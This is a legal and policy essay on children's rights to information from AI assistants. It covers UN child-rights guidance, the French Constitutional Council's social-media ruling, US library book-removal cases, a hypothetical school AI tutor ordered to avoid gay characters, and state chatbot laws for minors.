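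The Committee says schools and companies should not use content controls to restrict children's access to information, and should use them "only to prevent the flow of harmful material". This is less strict than it sounds, because its effect depends largely on who defines harm, and people who run filters generally believe that they block harmful material. A more useful requirement is that any filter be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that someone explain the reason for it to children in language suited to their age. An assistant that omits the 72-hour limit without saying so fails that requirement, even if the company had a good reason for the omission. If it told younger users that it couldn't give them the detail and explained why, it would at least meet the duty to explain.

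Unlike the American Library Association, the Committee wants providers to label content by age-appropriateness. It recommends robust age verification to keep children from products and services that are illegal for them, such as weapons, drugs and gambling, but it lists mandatory identity verification among the practices that may interfere unlawfully with a child's privacy. General-purpose assistants are legal for teenagers in most countries, so the comment offers little direct support for requiring every user of an assistant to prove their age.

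The 15-year-old could cite the comment's passage on health, under which states should ensure "safe, secure and confidential access to trustworthy health information and services". The children whom the Committee consulted mentioned sexuality and conception among the subjects they searched for. But this does not give her a right to get the information from ChatGPT. A state could meet the duty by funding a good helpline with trained staff, and an assistant that refused to answer would do her less harm if it sent her straight to that helpline.

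The comment also bears on alerts to parents. It says monitoring should be proportionate and suited to the child's capacities, because careless monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. The Committee would exempt online counselling services from any parental consent requirement. The 2026 UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR declaration goes further. It notes that a significant number of children have controlling, abusive or violent parents, and says parental authority should not unduly cut children off from independent help. That supports letting teenagers choose who receives a self-harm alert.

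### UN guidance on AI since 2025

International bodies have since written guidance specifically about AI, and some of it is more favorable to restrictions. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which the Committee on the Rights of the Child and UNICEF also signed. The signatories ask states to consider requiring age assurance on AI-driven platforms where necessary and proportionate. They also want AI that imitates human interaction to include safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment.

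In 2021 the Committee's general comment opposed using filters to restrict children's access to "information", but the newer ITU statement opposes using restrictions to block "age-appropriate information". This small change matters for teen modes because a company could block information about contraception and still comply with the newer wording by classing it as inappropriate for a 15-year-old. She would then have no grounds for complaint under that wording. The general comment remains the better guide to what the treaty requires, because the statement is a set of recommendations by many organisations.

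The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, inclusion and support for children's best interests. Its new material covers AI companions and draws partly on a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries. The list doesn't resolve conflicts between safety and access to information. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (June 2026) compares chatbot regulation in six jurisdictions. It treats conversational AI as a distinct and heightened risk for children and finds that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specifically for chatbots.

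UNICEF's more practical suggestion is to rely less on identifying children. Its paper *Child Centric AI* calls content filters, age checks and parental controls necessary, but argues that on their own "they treat children as an afterthought". Families share devices, and children end up using products made for adults. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* reports that a workshop on these problems pointed to minimum protections across all products that children use, combined with restricted access to some features. For an assistant, that could mean checking age only for something like sexual role play and giving every user competent crisis responses, so that a teenager mistaken for an adult would still get a crisis hotline number.

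*Getting Children's Safety Online Right*, a brief issued by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in May 2026, similarly advises lawmakers to aim age limits at clearly identified harms, as they do with pornography and gambling. OHCHR accepts that some uses of chatbots may qualify. The brief appeared as outright bans were spreading. Australia had barred under-16s from social media platforms in December 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia followed. According to UN Geneva (2026), the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that children can easily get around such bans and may move to riskier places.

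### The French Constitutional Council's decision on social media

France tried to ban social media for children under 15. Two groups of left-wing deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect, and the Council struck down the ban (*Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026*).

The judges started from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which protects the free communication of ideas. They held that this freedom now includes access to online services, including for minors, so any restriction must be suitable, necessary and proportionate. They accepted Parliament's aim of protecting younger children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud. The French constitution also requires protection of the child's best interests.

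The ban failed because it was too broad. It applied to any platform where users could connect, communicate, share content and discover other people, however dangerous or well protected it was. Parliament had exempted online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and some open-source projects. But the ban still covered mutual-help forums, messaging apps, games with strong social features, and networks connected with school activities. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that the ban could cover services whose risks to minors nobody had established.

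The law also treated every child under 15 alike. Parents who knew the risks could not lift the ban, narrow it or approve a particular service. The law did not allow for an assessment of the child's age, maturity or family situation, or of the kind of service involved. This reasoning is close to the idea of evolving capacities, although the Council relied on the French constitution and did not cite the UN Convention.

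The legislation also did not adequately protect privacy. To keep out children under 15, platforms would have to make all users, including adults, prove their age, and Parliament had set no conditions or limits for those checks.

According to a French Sénat report, the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had warned Parliament that the bill did not fairly balance children's best interests against their rights and those of their parents.

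The decision doesn't prevent France from restricting what assistants tell minors. The law concerned platforms that connect users to one another, while an assistant mostly talks to one person. The Council also explicitly accepted that Parliament may limit minors' access. A narrower law on companion chatbots, with evidence of specific risks and a role for parents, would be much more likely to be upheld. Annabelle Richard, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action*, doesn't expect the ruling to deter EU-wide measures either.

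France's Conseil constitutionnel counted the lack of a parental override against the ban, but Justice Scalia thought an override would not make such a law constitutional. A law that barred 14-year-olds from an assistant until a parent agreed would therefore be easier to defend in France than in the United States.

### Age bands in British and EU rules

Britain's data protection regulator applied the idea of gradual limits in its Age Appropriate Design Code, which has been in full effect since September 2021. The code applies to online services that children are likely to use, and asks them to consider five age groups: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. ChatGPT for Teens applies one set of rules to the last two. But the code covers personal data, so it is more relevant to how a company explains its privacy settings than to what an assistant may tell a 16-year-old about sex.

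The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For other harmful material, such as dangerous stunts, services must protect children "in age groups judged to be at risk". Parliament combined a few fixed limits with others that vary by age, broadly in line with Article 13(2). The Act as passed covers search services and services where users encounter each other's content, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside it.

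EU law is less specific about stages. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, platforms should fit their design to minors' developmental, cognitive and emotional needs. Like the French ban, Article 28 covers platforms that spread users' content. The EU's AI Act applies to assistants more directly. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in order to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That could cover an AI companion that manipulates a lonely 13-year-old, but it would not require an assistant to withhold facts.

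EU law also uses fixed ages. Where a company relies on consent to process a child's data, children can give that consent themselves from 16 by default, but countries may lower the age to 13. Belgium chose 13, Italy 14 and France 15. In 2025 Italy also began to require parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. A 14-year-old in France is no less mature than one in Italy, so these ages are compromises, not measurements of capacity. However, a company can apply a fixed age consistently, which nobody can guarantee for judgements about maturity.

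### Limits of the Convention as a guide

The Convention is not binding law in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, because the country signed it in 1995 but never ratified it. American judges occasionally mention it, as the Supreme Court did in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) when it abolished the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, but they decide cases under US law. Whether an American legislature may impose age limits on chatbots depends on the First Amendment.

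Even in countries that have ratified it, the Convention binds companies only indirectly, through governments. Under the UN's non-binding principles for business, companies also have a responsibility to respect children's rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants states to make companies assess the effects of their products on those rights and publish the results. Such an assessment of ChatGPT for Teens would have to count answers wrongly withheld as well as dangerous answers. The 15-year-old still couldn't sue OpenAI for breaking the treaty. Some states let children complain to the Committee, but only about the state's conduct and usually only after they have tried the national courts.

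"Best interests" can also justify opposite rules. In the French case, the legislature banned social media in the name of the child's best interests, and the deputies who challenged the law argued that the ban violated those interests by taking the choice away from parents. A company could also cite best interests to defend refusing to answer a child's questions about contraception. OHCHR insists that governments and companies cannot invoke the standard selectively, since it covers information and privacy as well as safety. Even so, two conscientious people could weigh all of a child's rights and disagree. The Committee's demand that decision-makers disclose their criteria is more practical, because it lets outsiders see what a company considered and what it ignored.

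An approach based on evolving capacities also raises a privacy problem that the other positions mostly avoid. To treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, a company needs to know more than whether a user is a minor. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms' duty to protect minors doesn't require them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, and the Committee wants age-based systems to collect as little data as possible.

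An automated *Gillick* test would need even more information about the child. To estimate a girl's maturity, a company might analyse her reasoning, her moods and what she says about her family. The general comment warns against using such inferences about a child's inner state to influence her behaviour or limit her opportunities. An assistant can avoid most of this by responding to what she writes in the current conversation and storing no profile of her maturity. It would then have no record of her the next time she asked, but that matters little for a question about contraception.

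## What court cases on removed library books say about minors' right to information

American courts don't apply the UN Convention, so a minor who wants material that a public school or library has withheld must rely on the First Amendment. Judges agree that the amendment includes a right to receive information, but they disagree about whether that right covers material the government buys and lends. Most of these disputes have been about library books. The answer now matters for AI too, because a school board that supplies an assistant can stop it from discussing a subject by adding one sentence to its instructions.

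### Lamont, Stanley and Tinker

The First Amendment mentions speech but not listening. The Supreme Court inferred a right to listen from the right to speak, most clearly in two cases from the 1960s.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. He could have received the magazine by returning the card, but the Court still struck down the law because people would hesitate to request something that officials had condemned.

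In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state has no business telling someone alone at home what to read or watch.

In both cases the government interfered with a person's access to material that someone else had produced. Neither decision required the government to supply anything, and the library cases largely depend on the difference between interfering with access and supplying material.

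The Court extended speech rights to pupils in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969). Schools had suspended three teenagers, aged 13, 15 and 16, for wearing black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the teenagers because nothing suggested that the armbands would substantially disrupt school. It added that pupils are not "closed-circuit recipients" of whatever the state chooses to tell them. The ruling protects what pupils say, but the Court did not decide what a school must let them read.

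### Board of Education v. Pico

The Supreme Court considered that question in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) but did not settle it. Members of the Island Trees school board, on Long Island, had picked up a list of objectionable books at a conference held by a conservative parents' group. In 1976 the board ordered the listed books removed from its schools, calling them "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Semitic, and just plain filthy". A committee of parents and staff recommended keeping several, but the board overruled it. Five pupils sued after the board kept nine books out, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*.

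Justice William Brennan proposed a test based on motive. Under this test, a board violates the Constitution if it removes a book to deny pupils access to ideas it disagrees with and would otherwise have kept the book. A board may still remove a book because it is pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable. Brennan applied the test only to removals from the library, not to purchases or the curriculum, where he thought schools had much more freedom.

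Only Justices Thurgood Marshall and John Paul Stevens joined all of Brennan's opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun joined most of it but not the part on a right to receive information. He thought the real wrong was the state's suppression of ideas. Justice Byron White agreed that the case should go to trial because nobody had established why the board acted, but he declined to say what the First Amendment required. The other four justices dissented, so the pupils won five to four without a majority for any constitutional rule.

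When no opinion has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, under a rule from *Marks v. United States* (1977). White's opinion was the narrowest, and it contained no First Amendment rule to follow. The board put the books back, so the trial he wanted never happened.

Justice William Rehnquist wrote the dissent that later judges quote most. He argued that a school doesn't stop pupils from receiving a book by removing it from the library, since they can buy it or borrow it elsewhere. He also thought that government has more freedom as an educator than as a regulator of private life. But he "cheerfully" conceded Brennan's point that a Democratic school board could not remove every book written by or favourable to Republicans.

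His point about other sources is stronger for adults than for children. A 12-year-old may have no money or bank card and no way to reach a bookshop, and the school library may be the only source she can use without asking a parent. Availability also can't settle the question alone, since Lamont could easily have got his magazine. The cases differ because the *Peking Review* wasn't the government's property.

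### Little v. Llano County

The most important recent ruling is the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025). The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and its precedents bind federal trial judges there. Seven patrons sued after Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from its three public libraries. Seven of the books were humorous stories for small children, such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The others included a history of the Ku Klux Klan, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, the sex-education book *It's Perfectly Normal*, and *Being Jazz*, a transgender teenager's memoir.

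The county's witnesses described the removals as routine weeding, in which librarians discard books that are damaged, outdated or seldom borrowed. The trial judge didn't believe them and found that officials had responded to complaints about "pornographic filth" and "CRT [critical race theory] and LGBTQ books". He ordered all 17 books returned to the shelves. On appeal, one judge would have restored all 17, a second only eight, and a third none, so the panel reduced the order to eight. The full court then reheard the case and ruled for the county by ten to seven.

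Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's opinion gives two reasons. Ten judges joined the part holding that nobody can challenge a library's removal of a book by invoking the right to receive information. Only seven joined the part holding that a library's choice of books is government speech, so that part lacks a majority and doesn't bind lower courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books* (2026) mistakenly attributes the government-speech reasoning to the ten-judge majority.

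Duncan's argument on the right to receive information has four steps:

1. Earlier cases such as *Lamont* stop the government from blocking other people's speech, and the patrons were demanding books from the government itself.
2. If a patron can challenge a removal, she can also challenge a refusal to buy, because either one leaves the shelf without the book.
3. Judges have no workable way to tell a bad motive from a good one. The two judges who had ruled for the patrons disagreed about nine of the 17 books.
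4. Anyone can still get the books elsewhere.

The third step hurt the patrons' case most. At the hearing, the judges asked whether a library could remove a racist book by a former Klansman because the librarian rejected its views. The patrons' lawyer said no. Few librarians would accept that restriction, and Duncan quoted an American Library Association handbook that tells them to discard books with racist content. Much like the patrons' argument, librarians' own distinction between selection and censorship depends on motive.

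Still, judges shouldn't give up on judging motive just because it is difficult. They do it routinely when an employee claims she lost her job because of her race. In Llano County there was also plenty of evidence of motive. The court accepted that county commissioners had ordered the removals after public complaints, which differs from a librarian checking which books nobody borrows.

Duncan argued that a library's choice of books is government speech, comparing the library to a museum. A museum expresses a view by choosing which paintings to hang, even though it doesn't adopt the message of each one. In the same way, he said, a library tells the public that the books it chooses are worth reading. He relied on *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), in which the Supreme Court let a city accept some donated monuments for its park and refuse others.

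Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, would have barred officials from removing books for being, in their view, "inappropriate, offensive, or otherwise undesirable". He denied that this would force a library to buy anything. He thought removing a book was worse than not buying it because removal lets officials prescribe what people may think, and he accused the majority of approving censorship in every public library in the circuit. Duncan answered that a library can impose an orthodoxy just as well by refusing to buy books. He is right, but a refusal to buy usually has an innocent explanation, such as cost, which rarely explains a removal because a book the library already owns costs almost nothing to keep.

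The Supreme Court declined to hear the patrons' case (petition 25-284) on 8 December 2025. The refusal sets no precedent and doesn't approve the ruling below, but it leaves *Little* in force in three states. *Little* doesn't show that minors have a weaker right to information than adults, because under its rule neither group has any claim to a particular library book.

### The Iowa litigation

Iowa's Senate File 496, a 2023 law, bars school libraries from holding any book that describes or depicts a sex act. The state argued that library books are government speech, so it was simply choosing what to say. In August 2024, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa and six other states, rejected that argument (Education Week, 2024). The judges reasoned that if the books were the state's own message, the state would be speaking incoherently, since the books contradict one another. But they also lifted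 the order blocking the law, because the trial judge had not properly compared its lawful and unlawful applications.

Duncan later replied that the Eighth Circuit was wrong to look for the message in the books' contents. On his theory, the library conveys its message by selecting books, so it doesn't matter that one book contradicts another.

The Eighth Circuit has since become much less favourable to pupils. *Walls v. Sanders* (2025) concerned an Arkansas law against "indoctrination" with critical race theory. Two high-school students claimed that their teachers were dropping material the students had a right to receive. They conceded that classroom teaching is government speech. The court held that this defeated their claim, because the Free Speech Clause doesn't limit what the government chooses to say. It also held that *Pico* decided nothing about the First Amendment.

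The trial judge in Iowa had meanwhile blocked the library law again. The Eighth Circuit lifted that order too, on 6 April, in *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026). The court said a student who wanted to borrow the books would probably lose, because their removal didn't prevent her from getting them elsewhere and taxpayers don't owe her the books of her choice. For publishers and authors, the court applied a standard from *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier* (1988), in which a principal had cut articles on pregnancy and divorce from a student newspaper. Under *Hazelwood*, a school may control speech that people could reasonably think it endorses, if the control is "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns".

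The Eighth Circuit thus avoided deciding whether a library's collection is government speech, because it thought Iowa would win under *Hazelwood* anyway. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with its earlier opinion. In 2024 it doubted that the public would think the state was speaking through its choice of library books, but in 2026 it held that a school library carries the school's endorsement. Endorsing a book isn't quite the same as speaking through it, but a parent who doesn't think the state speaks through library books is unlikely to think the school endorses them.

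The court also gave little attention to the difference between a six-year-old and a 17-year-old. Iowa's definition of "age-appropriate" refers to children's developing capacities, much as the UN Convention does, but the state's ban on books that describe or depict sex acts applies to every grade.

The publishers had challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that its unlawful applications substantially outweighed its lawful ones. Penguin Random House (2026) announced that, after the court refused to rehear the case, it and other publishers had filed a new, narrower complaint about nine particular books, including *1984*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Rape of Nanking*. Iowa will find it harder to defend removing those books than to defend a general ban on sexual content.

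*Eighth Circuit Holds That Students Lack Right to Receive Information in Curriculum* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that *Walls* fails to distinguish pupils from teachers. Teachers are paid to deliver the school's message, so it makes sense that they can't claim it as their own speech, but pupils are a captive audience. The comment warns that the Democratic board in Brennan's example, which even Rehnquist thought had gone too far, might now win. It favors asking instead whether a change to the curriculum has a legitimate educational purpose.

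Some courts already examine the motives behind curriculum decisions, evidently without taking over the school. In *Arce v. Douglas* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let pupils challenge the end of a Mexican American studies programme in Tucson. After a trial in 2017, a judge found that racial hostility had motivated the officials.

### Three Florida cases

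Florida has a law similar to Iowa's, but in *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reached the opposite result. The opinion describes a high-school junior who looked for Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* and a senior who looked for Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, both of which their schools had removed. Under the law, when a parent or county resident objects that a book is pornographic or describes sexual conduct, the school must take it off the shelf within five school days and keep it off until the objection is resolved.

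Judge Carlos Mendoza ruled that the ban on describing "sexual conduct" was unconstitutionally broad because it covered books that are not obscene even for minors and applied regardless of a book's value as a whole. He also rejected the argument that the removals were government speech. He reasoned that judgements about individual books might express a message, but a statute that removes books because of isolated passages involves no such judgements.

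That answers the museum comparison well, because a curator who rejects a painting has looked at it, whereas the public can't learn which novels are worth reading from a rule that removes every novel with a sex scene. Florida appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Jensen (2025), a critic of book bans, writes in the newsletter *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* that the state's opening brief relies heavily on *Little*.

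The second case tests viewpoint discrimination more directly. *And Tango Makes Three* is a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick, and nothing in it is sexual. The Escambia County school board removed it in 2023 after a teacher complained, and a trial judge sided with the board. The authors argued their appeal in the Eleventh Circuit in September 2026. Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book* reports their claim that the trial judge had invented a new exception letting governments regulate private speech. The board has to defend its objection to the family in the story, whereas Iowa could cite a long line of cases about sexual content in schools.

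The third case, also from Escambia County, is about who must testify and doesn't decide whether any book should return. In *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Escambia County School District* (2026), authors, publishers and a parent wanted to question board members under oath about their votes to remove books. The members claimed legislative privilege, which protects lawmakers from having to explain their legislative acts. On 19 October, the Eleventh Circuit held that the privilege didn't cover those votes, because the members had acted as administrators when they applied existing policies to particular books. The privilege still covers the adoption of the policies themselves. Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* reports that the panel was split.

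The board had been less protective of the plaintiffs. Its lawyers had already questioned students among them under oath, including a 7-year-old who wanted a picture book, according to *The Escambia school board deposed students* (Soule, 2026).

The ruling on testimony makes a motive test such as Brennan's much easier to apply, because the people who voted have to give their reasons. But if the Eleventh Circuit adopts the rule from *Little* in one of the other appeals, those reasons will no longer matter to a free-speech claim over library books.

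### A school orders its AI tutor to stop discussing gay characters

Suppose a public high school gives its students an AI tutor for English. The tutor discusses any novel they are reading until the school board orders staff to add an instruction not to discuss gay characters. A 16-year-old is writing about Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, in which the narrator, Celie, falls in love with the singer Shug Avery. The student asks how that love changes Celie, and the tutor offers to talk about the novel's use of letters instead.

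No court has decided a case like this, so the results below are predictions.

| Rule | What a judge would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan's opinion in *Pico* | Did the board mainly want to keep an idea it disliked from pupils? | The pupil could win if the tutor is like a library, but probably not if it is part of lessons |
| *Little*, the part ten judges joined | Is she demanding information from the government itself? | The board wins |
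| *Little*, the part seven judges joined | Is the board speaking by choosing what the tutor covers? | The board wins |
| *Walls* | Is the tutor part of classroom teaching? | If so, the board wins |
| *Robbins* | Could she get the information elsewhere? | The board wins against the pupil |
| *Arce* | Does the order serve a legitimate educational purpose? | The board needs a better reason than disapproval |
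| *Gibson* | Does the rule remove material that isn't obscene for minors, whatever its value? | The pupil has a good argument if the tutor is like a library |

Much depends on whether the tutor is more like a library or a lesson. If a teacher assigns it for homework, it looks like part of the curriculum, where even Brennan would have given the board wide freedom. It is closer to a library if pupils can ask it about anything they are reading. Most school assistants will be used both ways, perhaps in the same conversation.

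*Hazelwood* might help an author or a software company more than the pupil, since *Robbins* applied it to speakers. The Eighth Circuit's examples of what schools may legitimately restrict were a sexually explicit speech, condoms handed out in a student election, and profanity. An order against gay characters covers a couple holding hands, so a board would need some other educational reason for it, especially if the tutor still discusses Romeo and Juliet's wedding night.

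A state may already have decided what younger pupils can be taught. In *Iowa Safe Schools v. Reynolds* (2026), the Eighth Circuit lifted an order blocking part of an Iowa law that forbids instruction relating to sexual orientation from kindergarten through sixth grade. The court accepted the state's view that the ban covers only the compulsory curriculum, so it would probably apply to an AI tutor assigned to a fifth-grade class but not to one that children may use for their own reading. Iowa's definition of sexual orientation also includes heterosexuality, so a tutor that discussed straight couples but refused to discuss gay ones would be applying a more one-sided rule than the statute contains.

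Under the Eleventh Circuit's distinction, board members have to testify about why they removed one book, but not about why they adopted a general policy. An order covering every gay character in literature looks more like a policy. Oddly, a broader restriction might therefore be easier for the board to avoid explaining.

Rehnquist's argument about other sources supports the board well as long as the pupil can ask another assistant. The argument would be weaker if other assistants also restricted their answers to minors.

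*Little* and *Walls* concern only free speech, so the pupil has other claims even where they apply. The Supreme Court held in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968) that a state can't ban the teaching of evolution for conflicting with a religious doctrine. If board members said they wanted the order because homosexuality is a sin, *Epperson* would help her. A gay pupil could also argue that the order denies him equal protection. Both claims need evidence of the board's purpose, so a court would have to examine motive, which Duncan considered unworkable.

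The board could also cite parents' rights under *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, which lets some parents withdraw their children from lessons that conflict with their religion. But the board could excuse those children through their account settings, without changing the tutor for everyone else.

### If the vendor decides alone

The company that sells the tutor might instead change the product for all its customers without any order from the board, because it worries about losing contracts in conservative states. The pupil would get the same reply, but she would have no First Amendment claim against the company, because its decision isn't state action. Public funding alone doesn't make it state action. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school that got nearly all its funds from government was not a state actor when it dismissed staff.

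She might sue the district for continuing to use the tutor. That case would be difficult to win even under Brennan's test, since the district may not have noticed the change, and keeping a product because of its price doesn't show hostility to an idea. Her case would be stronger if emails showed that a board member had asked the company for the change, because the order would then have come from the government, even if the company wrote the instruction.

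A district that wants the protection of government speech has to accept the tutor's answers as its own. The Eighth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that government may control a message when it "enlists private entities" to convey it. A district could cite that language to defend its order, but it could not then easily describe the tutor as an outside product when the tutor invents a quotation from *The Color Purple* or tells a pupil that God disapproves of Shug. The answer about God could also cause legal trouble, because the Constitution's ban on establishing a religion applies to government speech.

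### Whether tuning a model is selection or removal

A district can make the tutor avoid gay characters by adding a standing instruction, having the company retrain the model, or buying a different model that never discussed them. Brennan's test would treat these methods differently because it covers removals but not purchases.

The standing instruction looks most like the removal of a library book. Someone decided to stop the tutor from discussing Celie and Shug, which it could do until Tuesday. Neither cost nor shelf space can explain that decision, and deleting the instruction would restore the answers at once.

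Buying a different model looks more like selection than removal. A district compares products on price, accuracy and privacy, and the one it prefers may happen to give little information about sex and relationships, so a judge would find it hard to isolate one reason for the choice. Retraining falls between selection and removal, depending on what the district asked for. A request to train the tutor not to discuss gay characters is a removal, whereas a request to make it better at grammar might change its answers about literature by accident.

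Under *Little*, these differences don't matter. Duncan thought that a library denies access to a book as much by never buying it as by removing it. The tutor examples give his point some support, because a board that knows judges examine removals could wait until its contract expires and then buy a tutor with the restriction built in.

The comparison with books also partly fails because an AI tutor writes its own answers. Removing *The Color Purple* from a library leaves a gap in the catalogue but doesn't change the novel's text. A tutor can describe Celie and Shug, who are lovers in the novel, as close friends. That is more like giving pupils an altered edition without telling them, and as with any silent omission, they would have no reason to look elsewhere. Government-speech doctrine might still protect the school, since the tutor's words are more plausibly the school's own than a novelist's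 are.

The seven judges who treated library collections as government speech applied three factors from *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022): the history of that kind of expression, whether the public would think the government was speaking, and how far the government controlled it. Applied to the school's AI tutor, these factors give mixed results. Schools have always chosen what to teach, and parents may well assume the tutor speaks for the school. But nobody at the school reads most of its answers before pupils do. The board's control is clearest on the one subject it has banned, so its order against gay characters would be the best evidence that the tutor's silence about them is the board's own message.

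Pupils would at least have better records than most library patrons, because the instruction has a date and an exact wording, and saved conversations could show how the tutor answered before it. But if the tutor stopped answering because of a routine update from the company, there might be no instruction to find and no board member to question.

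## Whether governments may require age limits on chatbots

A school board that restricts an AI tutor can argue that it is choosing its own teaching materials. A legislature needs a different defence when it tells OpenAI how ChatGPT must talk to teenagers at home, because it is regulating a private company's product. States have still passed such laws, and New York's, probably the strictest, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

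### Laws and bills on chatbots

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S 9051 (New York) | GUARD Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Same as SB 243 | Nearly all that hold a conversation | All chatbots for age checks, AI companions for the ban |
| Main effect on minors | Reminders, limits on sexual content | Time limits, less memory, no romance or excessive flattery | None of 12 listed features | No AI companions |
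| Can a parent loosen it? | Not addressed | Partly | No | No |
| Penalties | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per affected child, plus private suits for actual harm | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $250,000 per violation, plus criminal fines |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Signed; starts in January 2027 | Awaiting a Senate vote in June 2026 |

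California's first law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so it may cover ChatGPT even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of the follow-up bill, says ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says makers of general-purpose chatbots may still be unsure whether the law covers them.

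SB 243 restricts minors' access to very little information. Apart from notices and reminders, it requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to have sex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same session. It would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he feared it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban".

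He signed its successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its sponsors call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that even OpenAI supports it.

The final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the child protections. It determines age mainly from a signal sent by the user's phone or computer, where a parent has entered the child's age band. By default, children get at most an hour per session and two hours a day, they receive no push notifications, and the chatbot carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these defaults.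 The memory rule is looser from the age of 16, and companies must let parents block the chatbot completely only for children under 16. These age distinctions are modest steps toward the gradual limits that the UN Convention favours.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute lets the company either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Companies will therefore not always have to alert parents, contrary to what Lecher wrote. A company should not send an alert if it risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any alert it does send. A teenager with a violent father is better protected under this rule than under OpenAI's current alerts. However, once a company knows that a child has seriously harmed himself because of conversations with the chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable.

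A 15-year-old who asks about emergency contraception could still get a full answer in California. But one clause requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child. Explaining how levonorgestrel works is neither diagnosis nor treatment, but a nervous company might regard "take it today" as treatment. Lawmakers added an exception for age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but it doesn't mention contraception.

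California may also have accidentally created a six-month gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and bills of this kind normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers that period, companies will owe minors less in the first half of 2027 than they did in 2026.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

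New York's definition is much wider. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, despite the word "companion" in the title. A research or customer-service tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects.

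The law then lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. Some are obviously dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or telling a child to keep the conversations secret. Others are part of ordinary conversation, such as presenting something as the assistant's personal opinion, flattering the user, implying a professional relationship with her, or asking about her feelings unless she raises them. A company can offer these features only to users it has verified are adults. It can't take a user's word that she is over 18, and it must offer at least one verification method that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous.

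Emergency contraception is not among the twelve, but one of them could affect the answer. An assistant may not use health or personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If the girl told the assistant on Saturday when she had had sex and came back on Monday, it couldn't work out from that whether she was still within 72 hours unless she told it again. On its face, the same rule stops an assistant from considering on Wednesday that a boy sounded suicidal on Monday.

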